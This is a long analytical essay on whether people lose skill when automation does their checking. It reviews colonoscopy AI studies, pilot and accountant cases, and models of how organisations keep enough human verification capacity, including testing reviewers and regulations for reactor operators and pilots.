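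The six-point fall in adenoma detection may be due more to a change in the patients than to a change in the doctors. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, with and without the software, against 795 in the first. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and for more than a third of patients the researchers didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination. But the patients would have to differ quite a lot between the two periods to explain the fall. Patients aged 60 or over were more than twice as likely as younger ones to have an adenoma found, but their share would still have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points for age alone to account for it.

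The results with the software switched on are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before they ever had it. In a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the software's usual benefit was about eight percentage points. So either the doctors' own contribution had fallen a great deal, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Data from Polish clinics that had no AI that winter would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

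Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The five women among the 19 fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The clinics with the highest starting rates also fell the most. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by ordinary ones. Doctors who hurry also find less, whatever their skill, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody recorded withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out.

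Even if the fall was real and the doctors caused it, it seems unlikely that people with decades of experience forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled less over the image when the software was on. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors pay less attention to the part of the job the tool does and more to the rest. If either explanation is right, the fall looks more like inattention than deskilling, and doctors might recover quickly once they knew about it.

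In their published reply, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say trials must now determine whether the effect is real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also describes the effect as a signal from one weakly designed study.

### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

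The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas) of 5 mm or more. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the software was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio comparing after with before was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six doctors got better and three got worse.

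The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, a drop of less than half the gain. The last figure gives more weight to four of the seven doctors, because the other three, all with below-average rates from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which gives little sign of either learning or loss. This estimate doesn't correct for differences between patients. Patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease, so the estimate may slightly overstate how well they did in the last phase.

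On average, about 17 months separated these doctors' first-phase and last-phase examinations. If they would normally have improved in that time, a flat result could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after about 300 procedures, so perhaps these doctors would not have improved anyway. A comparison group of trainees who never used the software would have shown whether they would have. Detection without the software also did not decline in a three-year study by Okumura and others, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning over such a long period makes the result hard to interpret.

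The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid too little attention to the software to become dependent on it. It didn't measurably help them while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it.

### Can the Polish and Norwegian results both be true?

The Polish results and those for experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with the same true effect. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so any true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 fits both. A doctor who starts at 28% would then fall to between 23% and 26%, a loss of about two to five points. Comparing the two odds ratios directly gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence that the effects differ.

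Both studies could also be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after the software is removed. If so, the Polish result is better evidence of how doctors perform during a brief outage, and the Norwegian result of how they perform after a clinic gives up the tool.

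The studies also differ in what they counted, since the Polish measure includes adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one ignores polyps under 5 mm. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software's benefit came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. A doctor who had stopped searching carefully for the tiniest growths would score worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. Less careful searching for tiny growths would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland, although nobody has tested this explanation.

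### Doctors who trained with the software

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied doctors who were still learning colonoscopy. Three trained with AI detection software and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

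The AI-trained doctors spent about nine minutes on withdrawal and the others about eight, although withdrawal time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to look more thoroughly. That would be a useful habit, but it isn't strictly an AI-taught skill, since a human supervisor could also tell trainees to slow down.

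The published confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, understates the uncertainty because it treats 6,000 patients as independent. The comparison is between three doctors who trained with AI and three who did not, and they were not assigned at random. Before they had any software, the 13 Norwegian doctors ranged from 11.6% to 46.2%, partly because they saw different patients. If the Polish trainees varied as much, two groups of three picked at random would differ by more than five points about half the time. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had done better than all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if training with AI made no difference.

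| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Orzeszko and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 6 newly trained |
| Comparison | Same doctors before AI and on later days with it off | Same doctors before AI and after its removal | Doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it |
| Exposure to AI | About three months, on some days only | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | At least 500 supervised examinations |
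| What counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Unaided detection | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | 35.5% with AI training, 30.3% without |
| Main rival explanations | Different patients, regression to the mean | Little reliance on the tool, ordinary learning over time | Differences between six individuals |

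The Kraków result doesn't contradict the decline in the Polish study, because a tool can make experts less careful about a habit while helping novices form it. But the Kraków result comes from only six doctors, so it is weak evidence that this happens. The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to have a large and lasting loss of skill after some months of use, though a small or temporary loss is quite possible. None of the studies shows what would happen after ten years.

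### Pilots after decades of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off various combinations of their automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly by hand from basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

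The pilots could mostly still fly by hand. With the autopilot off, hardly any strayed off course as they approached the airport area, but they missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes. Their control was less steady during an aborted landing, the busiest part of the test. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer, which tracks the plane's position and moves on to the next leg of the route by itself. Without it, pilots have to work out where they are, consult the chart and reset their equipment at each point. Nobody in the group had been practising this. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned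 the older equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it, but they failed to keep track of what came next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the failure warnings and then made instruments fail. In almost every case, the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but many didn't follow this up. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked it against the others in the cockpit, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

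The researchers had no scores for these pilots from before they used automation, so the test can't prove that they got worse. Navigating by hand and diagnosing a hidden fault may just be harder than holding a course. But a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others did have a baseline. They trained people to a set standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills lasted, while memory for procedures and awareness of position declined.

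Casner and colleagues think the decline depends on what pilots do with the time that automation frees. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the flight computer on and 5% with it off, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who follow along as the computer works may get enough mental practice to keep the skill. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the minds of people who find navigation difficult might also wander more.

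### Accountants who lost their software

Skill loss can go unnoticed as long as the automation works. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, call this "latent" deskilling. They studied a Finnish IT company where non-AI software had done the accounting for fixed assets for over a decade, including calculating how much value equipment loses each year. In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people using spreadsheets.

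*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In interviews, they said they had to relearn complex manual procedures and that the risk of mistakes was high. They had remained responsible for the results throughout, and in Finland an accountant can be punished for false tax reports.

The researchers held 18 interviews, only some with people who did this kind of accounting, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after the change. The company had replaced its main accounting system at the same time, so some of the trouble may have come from unfamiliar software. Still, the case illustrates how a company can fail to notice a loss of skill. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes a loop in which relying on automation makes people complacent.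 They then pay less attention to what the system is doing, to whether its output is right and to keeping up their own competence. Their skill erodes, possibly without them or their managers realising it.

### Skill that survives when the tool is off

Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the customer-support agents whose AI tool suggested replies still handled chats faster during outages than before they had the tool. Speed doesn't show whether the chats were handled well, and some of the gain may have come from experience. But the agents had still practised much of their job while using the tool, whereas the accountants' software left them nothing comparable to do.

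How much skill people retain may also depend on what they knew beforehand. Yao summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and others with patent lawyers, who wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than a comparison group, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. More of the juniors did well than in the comparison group, but more also did badly. The researchers attribute this to AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

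Yao looked for the same split in competitive programming. The study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some also reached the finals of international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so relied on a pattern that AI help would plausibly leave in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error.

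Among users who hadn't reached the supervised finals, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among users who had reached the finals, there was no clear link. Among 67 university finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI, about 0.16 more on an average of 4.8. Yao concludes that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practice, and that qualifying rounds without AI screen out the second group.

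This is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. The change in practice habits didn't begin when the AI tools came out, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, not on the easy ones that AI was most likely to solve right away. The two main findings also use different measures: smaller rating gains are associated with how strong a user's pattern was, and higher team scores with how much it had changed. The change measure predicted nothing when Yao tried it on the open website. Most of these people were also still learning, so a smaller gain means they improved more slowly, not that they lost a skill.

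Yao makes a more practical point that holds even if the pattern is a poor measure of AI use: someone who understands a solution and someone who pasted it in can leave identical practice records. An employer who wants to know which of them could check an AI's code therefore has to watch them work without AI.

### Which skills are most exposed?

In these cases, people struggled most with mental work that the automation had taken over completely, such as keeping track of a plane's position or calculating depreciation. They did better at skills they had once practised until automatic, like steering, and at work where they still made each decision, like answering customers. Looking for polyps is somewhere in between, because the software draws boxes around possible polyps but the doctor still has to move the camera and watch the screen. This suggests a modest loss of skill at most, which is roughly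 consistent with the colonoscopy studies.

Code review relies heavily on the kind of skill that is vulnerable to loss. If an engineer is like the pilots, she may still notice that something is wrong long after she has stopped being good at diagnosing it. The novices in Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment also did worst at diagnosing errors, although they had never had that skill.

In polyp detection, as in her job, a tool can steer where people look. In a letter printed beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors start looking for the software's boxes instead of polyps. They also point out that the software gives no warning when a doctor has exposed part of the bowel poorly or withdrawn the camera too fast. A code-review tool may likewise flag suspicious lines but give no warning that the change doesn't account for customers who place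 the same order twice on purpose.

The differences are larger. The doctors did the work themselves, with help, and the researchers measured how much they found. None of the three colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors became worse at overruling the software when it boxed normal tissue or missed an adenoma. A doctor also knows beforehand what an adenoma looks like, can recognise one in a moment and can send it to a laboratory to check. The engineer often doesn't know what kind of mistake she is looking for, and may need an hour's reasoning to be sure she has found one.

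Open-ended diagnosis is a closer match, but there is very little evidence on whether doctors lose skill at it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently couldn't tell when to adopt the model's reasoning over their own, or didn't try. This was a failure of assisted judgement, and the trial didn't test whether months of such help would change how well doctors reason alone. The Polish colonoscopy study is the only one on retained skill among the nine that Sánchez appraises in detail.

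## Why might an organisation let checking skill run down, and how could it keep enough?

If an automated checker catches nearly every error, the time reviewers spend practising without it brings little benefit until the checker fails. An organisation can therefore let its reviewers' skill decline without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their main example, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm of every missed error. With a very good checker, its reviewers still catch only about one error in five when the checker first fails.

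Their model covers ordinary errors and outages that people notice. For example, the online shop's code-analysis service might go down, or the shop might rewrite part of its software in a language the service can't analyse.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A reviewer scores a hit when she flags a faulty change and a false alarm when she flags a good one. The hit rate alone doesn't measure skill, because a reviewer who flagged everything would hit every fault. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

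$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%. A reviewer who flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of good ones has a d′ of 1.645. A second reviewer, who flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of good ones, has a d′ of 1.68. The second reviewer catches many more faults mainly because she flags changes more readily, and she is hardly any better at telling good changes from bad ones. Someone who flags changes at random has a d′ of 0.

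Gan and Gan assume that reviewers draw on three independent sources of evidence, whose contributions to the square of d′ add up:

$$d'^2 = \text{baseline evidence} + \text{human skill} + \text{automated checker}$$

Baseline evidence is what people could notice without special training, for instance from simple tests. In the main example, it has a value of 0.25, and reviewers may flag 5% of good work. Using only this evidence, reviewers would catch 12.6% of errors.

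### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Evidence usually has diminishing returns. The formula gives the following results for reviewers who have two units of skill and acquire a third.

| Checker | Errors caught with 2 units of skill | With 3 units | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| Weak (worth 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong (worth 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

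Extra checking skill is as useful as ever during an outage, but an organisation with a strong checker gets almost nothing from it on ordinary days, which are most days. If the organisation was spending just enough on skill before it improved the checker, the last part of that spending is no longer worth it.

A checker can make skill more valuable when the limit on false alarms is very strict. If reviewers may flag no more than about 2.3% of good work, evidence can have increasing returns, because people with weak evidence are hardly ever sure enough to flag anything. At a limit of 1%, one unit of skill raises detection by 8 percentage points, from 3.4% to 11.4%, when people have only the baseline. It raises detection by 9 points, from 11.4% to 20.4%, when they also have a very weak checker, worth one unit. Gan and Gan prove that skill can gain value in this way only where detection is below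 one half. Even under a strict limit, then, improving a checker reduces the incentive to invest in skill if the checker and the baseline already catch at least half of the errors.

Adding the reviewer's contribution to the checker's may also be wrong. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, so improving them could make expertise more valuable. And if the reviewer and the checker tend to miss the same errors, together they catch fewer of them than the sum implies.

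### When the checker fails

In the main example, an organisation decides each period how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to pay for. It minimises the cost of upkeep plus the harm from missed errors. Skill fades by 15% per period. The checker is down 20% of the time, and an outage lasts a little over eight periods on average. Gan and Gan calculated what three such organisations, each with a different checker, would do, and what would happen if the checker failed after working for a long time.

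| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Units of skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium (6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong (16) | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the three sources add up to 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, which makes d′ about 4.09 and gives 99.3% detection. Without the checker, the total is only 0.73, so d′ falls to 0.85 and detection to 21.5%. The reviewers then do little better than untrained people. The organisation with the weak checker loses far less when its checker fails, because its reviewers had been supplying most of the evidence.

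These results come from a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of forgetting and the pattern of outages as illustrations, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The example shows that a sensible organisation can end up in this position, but not that any real one has. The colonoscopy and pilot studies are consistent with skill fading under automation, but none tested whether a better tool leads an organisation to invest less in its people.

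The organisation with the strong checker isn't making a mistake by its own standard. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. This comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. In practice, errors could easily be more common during outages, since a major software change can both break the checker and introduce bugs. An organisation that ignored this would keep too little skill even by its own standard.

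Average uptime is a poor guide to how much skill is worth keeping. Suppose two checkers are both down 20% of the time, but one fails at random from period to period and the other has rare, long outages. With the medium checker and random failures, the first unit of skill prevents harm worth 2.46 in the model's units, whether or not the checker is currently working. With long outages, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation facing long outages therefore has less reason to prepare while the checker works, even though the skill would be worth more once the checker failed.

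### Why retraining comes too late

If a manager waits until the checker fails to retrain people, their remaining skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers need one unit of skill to meet their target, lose 10% of their skill each period, and start training that first helps four periods into the outage. If they begin with exactly one unit, they meet the target in the first period but miss it in the next three, as their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73.

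To meet it throughout, they have to start with more:

$$\text{starting skill} \ge \frac{\text{required skill}}{q^{\,L-1}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of skill that survives each period and $L$ is the number of periods before new training helps. With $q = 0.9$ and $L = 4$, the starting stock is $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372. It falls to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1, and training has begun to help by the next period. Catching half of all errors without a checker takes 2.46 units, so at this rate of loss an organisation with that target would need about 3.37 units when the outage began.

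The organisations in the earlier example faced an easier problem because new training took effect after only one period. With a longer delay, the organisation with the strong checker would have stayed near the bottom for longer.

Training already under way reduces the stock of skill an organisation needs. If a course started last year adds 0.1 units each period, it replaces what people lose, and one unit is enough. Checking by hand during the outage may also keep people in practice, which would lower the requirement too, but Gan and Gan leave this out of the basic calculation.

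### The lowest cost or a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives little weight to rare outages. A guaranteed minimum, such as "catch at least half of the errors at any time", must be met even during those outages. The two aims can therefore require different amounts of skill, even if the organisation pays for all the harm it causes.

Gan and Gan report what this guarantee would cost, using results from a companion paper by Li Gan. All three organisations start with 2.5 units of skill.

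| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of always catching at least half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 1.835 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.701 | 0.106 (about 15%) |

The first two organisations would keep enough skill anyway. The third would have to pay extra, but its total of 0.807 is still a third less than the medium checker costs. So the guarantee is a reason to spend some of the savings on skill, not to reject the better checker.

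A guaranteed minimum also doesn't require anyone to estimate how often outages will happen, which is difficult when an organisation has had only one or two. But somebody still has to choose the level, and high levels are expensive. Catching 90% of errors without a checker takes 8.31 units of skill, far more than any of the three organisations keeps. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed error does, and it probably isn't for a shop that occasionally fails to send a second order.

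Many organisations don't pay for all the harm they cause. If the organisation with the medium checker bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and its reviewers would catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. Stricter liability would help, but an organisation that bears all the harm can still fall short of a minimum skill level if nobody requires it to meet one.

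### Workers who take their skill elsewhere

Employers also have reason to underinvest because trained people can leave. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much work to route through a worker. Involving her reduces output now, because she is worse at the task than the AI, but it can build the skill she needs to take over later.

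If workers can't change employers, the firm invests most in the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and it can bring them up to a useful level without paying the higher wages of more skilled people. It trains no one beyond the level a backup needs. If workers can change employers and firms pay the same standard wage, firms also compete by offering jobs that build skills. This favours the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level, since extra skill raises their future wages most and involving them costs the firm least.

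Mobility can therefore move training from the bottom of the workforce towards the top, and it can also reduce training overall. When workers don't care much about what a job will teach them, a firm gains little from offering training, and it still loses part of its investment whenever somebody leaves. In one numerical example, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully. The other doesn't involve its workers at all but later hires people the first has trained, and it earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47).

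Singh and colleagues separate the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). For a firm whose workers can't leave, they find that greater future reliability reduces training, but greater future capability doesn't affect it. This seems to contradict Gan and Gan, who find that a checker which is better while it works leads to less skill. The results differ because Gan and Gan's reviewers add evidence even while the checker works, so a better checker replaces some of what they contribute. In Singh and colleagues' model, the skill the firm is building is useful only when the AI fails. Which model better fits the shop's engineer depends on whether she still catches faults that the tool misses, as in Gan and Gan's model, or is only a backup, as in Singh and colleagues'.

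With capability and reliability separated, Bainbridge's argument from 1983 becomes a formula. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a worker keeps her skill only if the share of the work that involves her is at least

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the AI fails, $\phi$ is how fast she learns and $\gamma$ is how fast she forgets. One of their illustrations uses $\phi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. With those values, if the AI fails 45% of the time, she must take part in 57% of the work. If it fails 5% of the time, she must take part in 92%, because failures no longer give her much practice.

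The exact figures depend on an assumed learning curve, and the model makes the doubtful assumption that workers at least as good as the AI never lose skill, however little they do. It therefore leaves out skill loss among experienced professionals, the people most organisations would expect to take over.

### A workforce that splits in two

The first two models concern the employer's choices, but workers also decide how hard to try. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) assumes that people put in whatever effort suits them in the short run, that effort builds skill, and that skill fades. In the simplest version of the model, better AI help lets people reach their target output with less effort.

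The model has a ladder of skill levels. People climb from one level to the next at a rate $\lambda$ that depends on their effort $e$, and slip down at a constant rate $\mu$. In the long run, the shares of people on neighbouring levels satisfy

$$\frac{\text{share on level } k+1}{\text{share on level } k} = \frac{\lambda(e_k)}{\mu}$$

If AI help leads people at every skill level to put in less effort, they gain skill more slowly and the workforce becomes less skilled overall. Total output can then fall, even though the help maintains or raises output at each level. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. Aouad and colleagues find that it occurs when skill fades quickly and depends strongly on effort, so they expect it more for new and advanced skills than for basic ones.

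The workforce splits into low-skilled and high-skilled groups when effort starts to rise with skill. Suppose there are three skill levels, and people on the lowest climb at half the rate at which people slip back, while people on the middle level climb at twice that rate. The workforce then settles at 40% on the lowest level, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top. This can't happen in the simplest version of the model, because skilled people need less effort to do the job. Aouad and colleagues get a split by assuming that the AI is sometimes wrong and that people differ in how well they judge its output. People with an early advantage can then put in more effort and pull further ahead.

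A split like this would be easy to overlook, because a team in which half the reviewers catch nearly everything and the rest catch very little can have the same average as a team of moderately good ones. The team's performance during an outage would then depend heavily on which reviewers were on duty.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a more reliable tool can make results worse. Suppose doing a task properly takes a worker effort equivalent to 20% of the task's value, and she can't check the AI's work before deciding whether to do the task herself. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she is better off doing the task herself, and it always gets done. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she is better off leaving the task to it, and 10% of tasks fail. She benefits from the more reliable AI, but the organisation gets less output. An organisation could change the outcome by making the AI's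 work easier to check or by making mistakes have worse consequences for her.

### Testing reviewers with the checker off

An employer can't use any of the three models to measure how much skill its own staff have, and headcount doesn't measure it either. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. Someone who counted only reviewers would have thought that capacity had grown faster than demand.

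One proposal is to test reviewers directly. An organisation first decides which kind of error it needs to catch and what information reviewers would still have during an outage. It then gives them new cases for which it knows the right answers. Serious errors are often too rare to supply enough cases, so the organisation can plant known errors in work it has already verified and remove them before release. It scores false alarms as well as hits, and tests reviewers with and without the checker, and the checker alone.

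Suppose the shop tests its engineers on 100 faulty changes and 100 good ones, with these results:

| Who checks | Faulty changes flagged | Good changes flagged | d′² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers without the tool | 50 | 5 | 2.7 |
| The tool alone | 91 | 5 | 8.9 |
| Engineers with the tool | 91 | 5 | 8.9 |

If the engineers and the tool supplied independent evidence and the engineers used all of it, their combined score would be 2.7 + 8.9 = 11.6, which corresponds to catching about 96 faulty changes. With the tool, the engineers caught 91, the same as the tool alone. Either they noticed the same things as the tool or they deferred to it. This result would be a warning sign of over-reliance, but a single test can't establish it, because a gap of five in a hundred could easily be chance.

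Sample size is a general problem for these tests. With 100 faulty and 100 good cases, the standard error on the engineers' unaided score of 2.7 is about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that they are far below the 8.6 they would need to catch 90% of errors, but not to detect the loss from one period of forgetting, which is 0.37 in Gan and Gan's example. To measure how fast skill fades, an organisation would have to use many more cases, wait longer between tests or pool results from several teams.

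It would also need records of what people did between the tests. Gan and Gan recommend logging actual unaided checks and diagnoses, because job titles and course attendance don't show whether anyone practised. With these records, an organisation can estimate how much of each score carries over to the next test and how much practice and training add. Regular tests of the checker are also useful, because a drop in its score on cases from current work may mean it has been failing unnoticed.

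Planted errors cover only the kinds of error someone has thought of. The test cases should also resemble the work engineers would do during an outage. If the checker fails because the software has changed, the engineers will face unfamiliar code, and a good score on familiar code could mislead the shop about how well they would cope.

People can practise on simulated cases as well as live work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and others in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Simulated cases can include faults that an engineer might otherwise meet once in ten years. But they may leave out much of the variety of real work, so an organisation should check whether people who train on them get better at new cases.

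No one has yet tested the whole chain, in which a better checker leads people to practise less and so become worse at unaided detection. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it. If unaided scores held up despite less practice, skill in that job would last longer than the model assumes, and the organisation could stop worrying about losing it. If a little training kept the scores up, the problem would be real but easy to fix.

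### What reactor operators and pilots must do

US law already requires recent practice in two industries. The rule for reactor operators is *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. As of July 2026, an operator at a power reactor had to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. Gan and Gan add that operators take an operating test each year and practise specified emergencies annually, on a simulator if necessary.

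These rules may soon change, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising the part of its regulations that contains them, according to its slides *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, they must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing by instruments at the lowest permitted visibility.

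The airline rule doesn't set a minimum amount of manual flying, and it covers only takeoffs and landings. The 747 pilots that Casner and colleagues tested had the most trouble with navigating and diagnosing faults, and three ordinary takeoffs and landings would give them little practice at either. The reactor rules seem better designed in this respect, because they combine a minimum amount of work with regular tests and emergency practice.

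Aviation also shows that when a regulator encourages practice without measuring it, it has little way of knowing whether its advice makes a difference. In 2013, after seeing an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. According to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient at flying manually, and that it wasn't in a good position to determine how often they did so. Recent practice does seem to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, it predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did.

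The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent to these rules. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but, as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

An organisation could apply the structure of the reactor rules to AI overseers by requiring a minimum number of unaided checks, a periodic test without the checker, and supervised work for anyone who falls behind. Gan and Gan would set the minimum by how many errors people need to catch, not by hours. The hours still give a rough idea of the time involved, since the reactor rules' seven 8-hour shifts per quarter are about 11% of a full-time job. Reactor operators do their ordinary work during those shifts, but a code reviewer would have to switch off a good tool and work more slowly than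 usual.

### When another safeguard is better

Maintaining checking skill is worthwhile only if people are the best available backup, and often they aren't. One alternative is to flag more during an outage. If reviewers may flag 20% of good changes instead of 5%, the organisation with the strong checker catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails, without any additional skill. The skill needed to catch 90% also falls by about half, from 8.31 units to 4.26. The drawback is that reviewers hold up four times as many good changes, which an organisation could probably tolerate for a few days but not for months.

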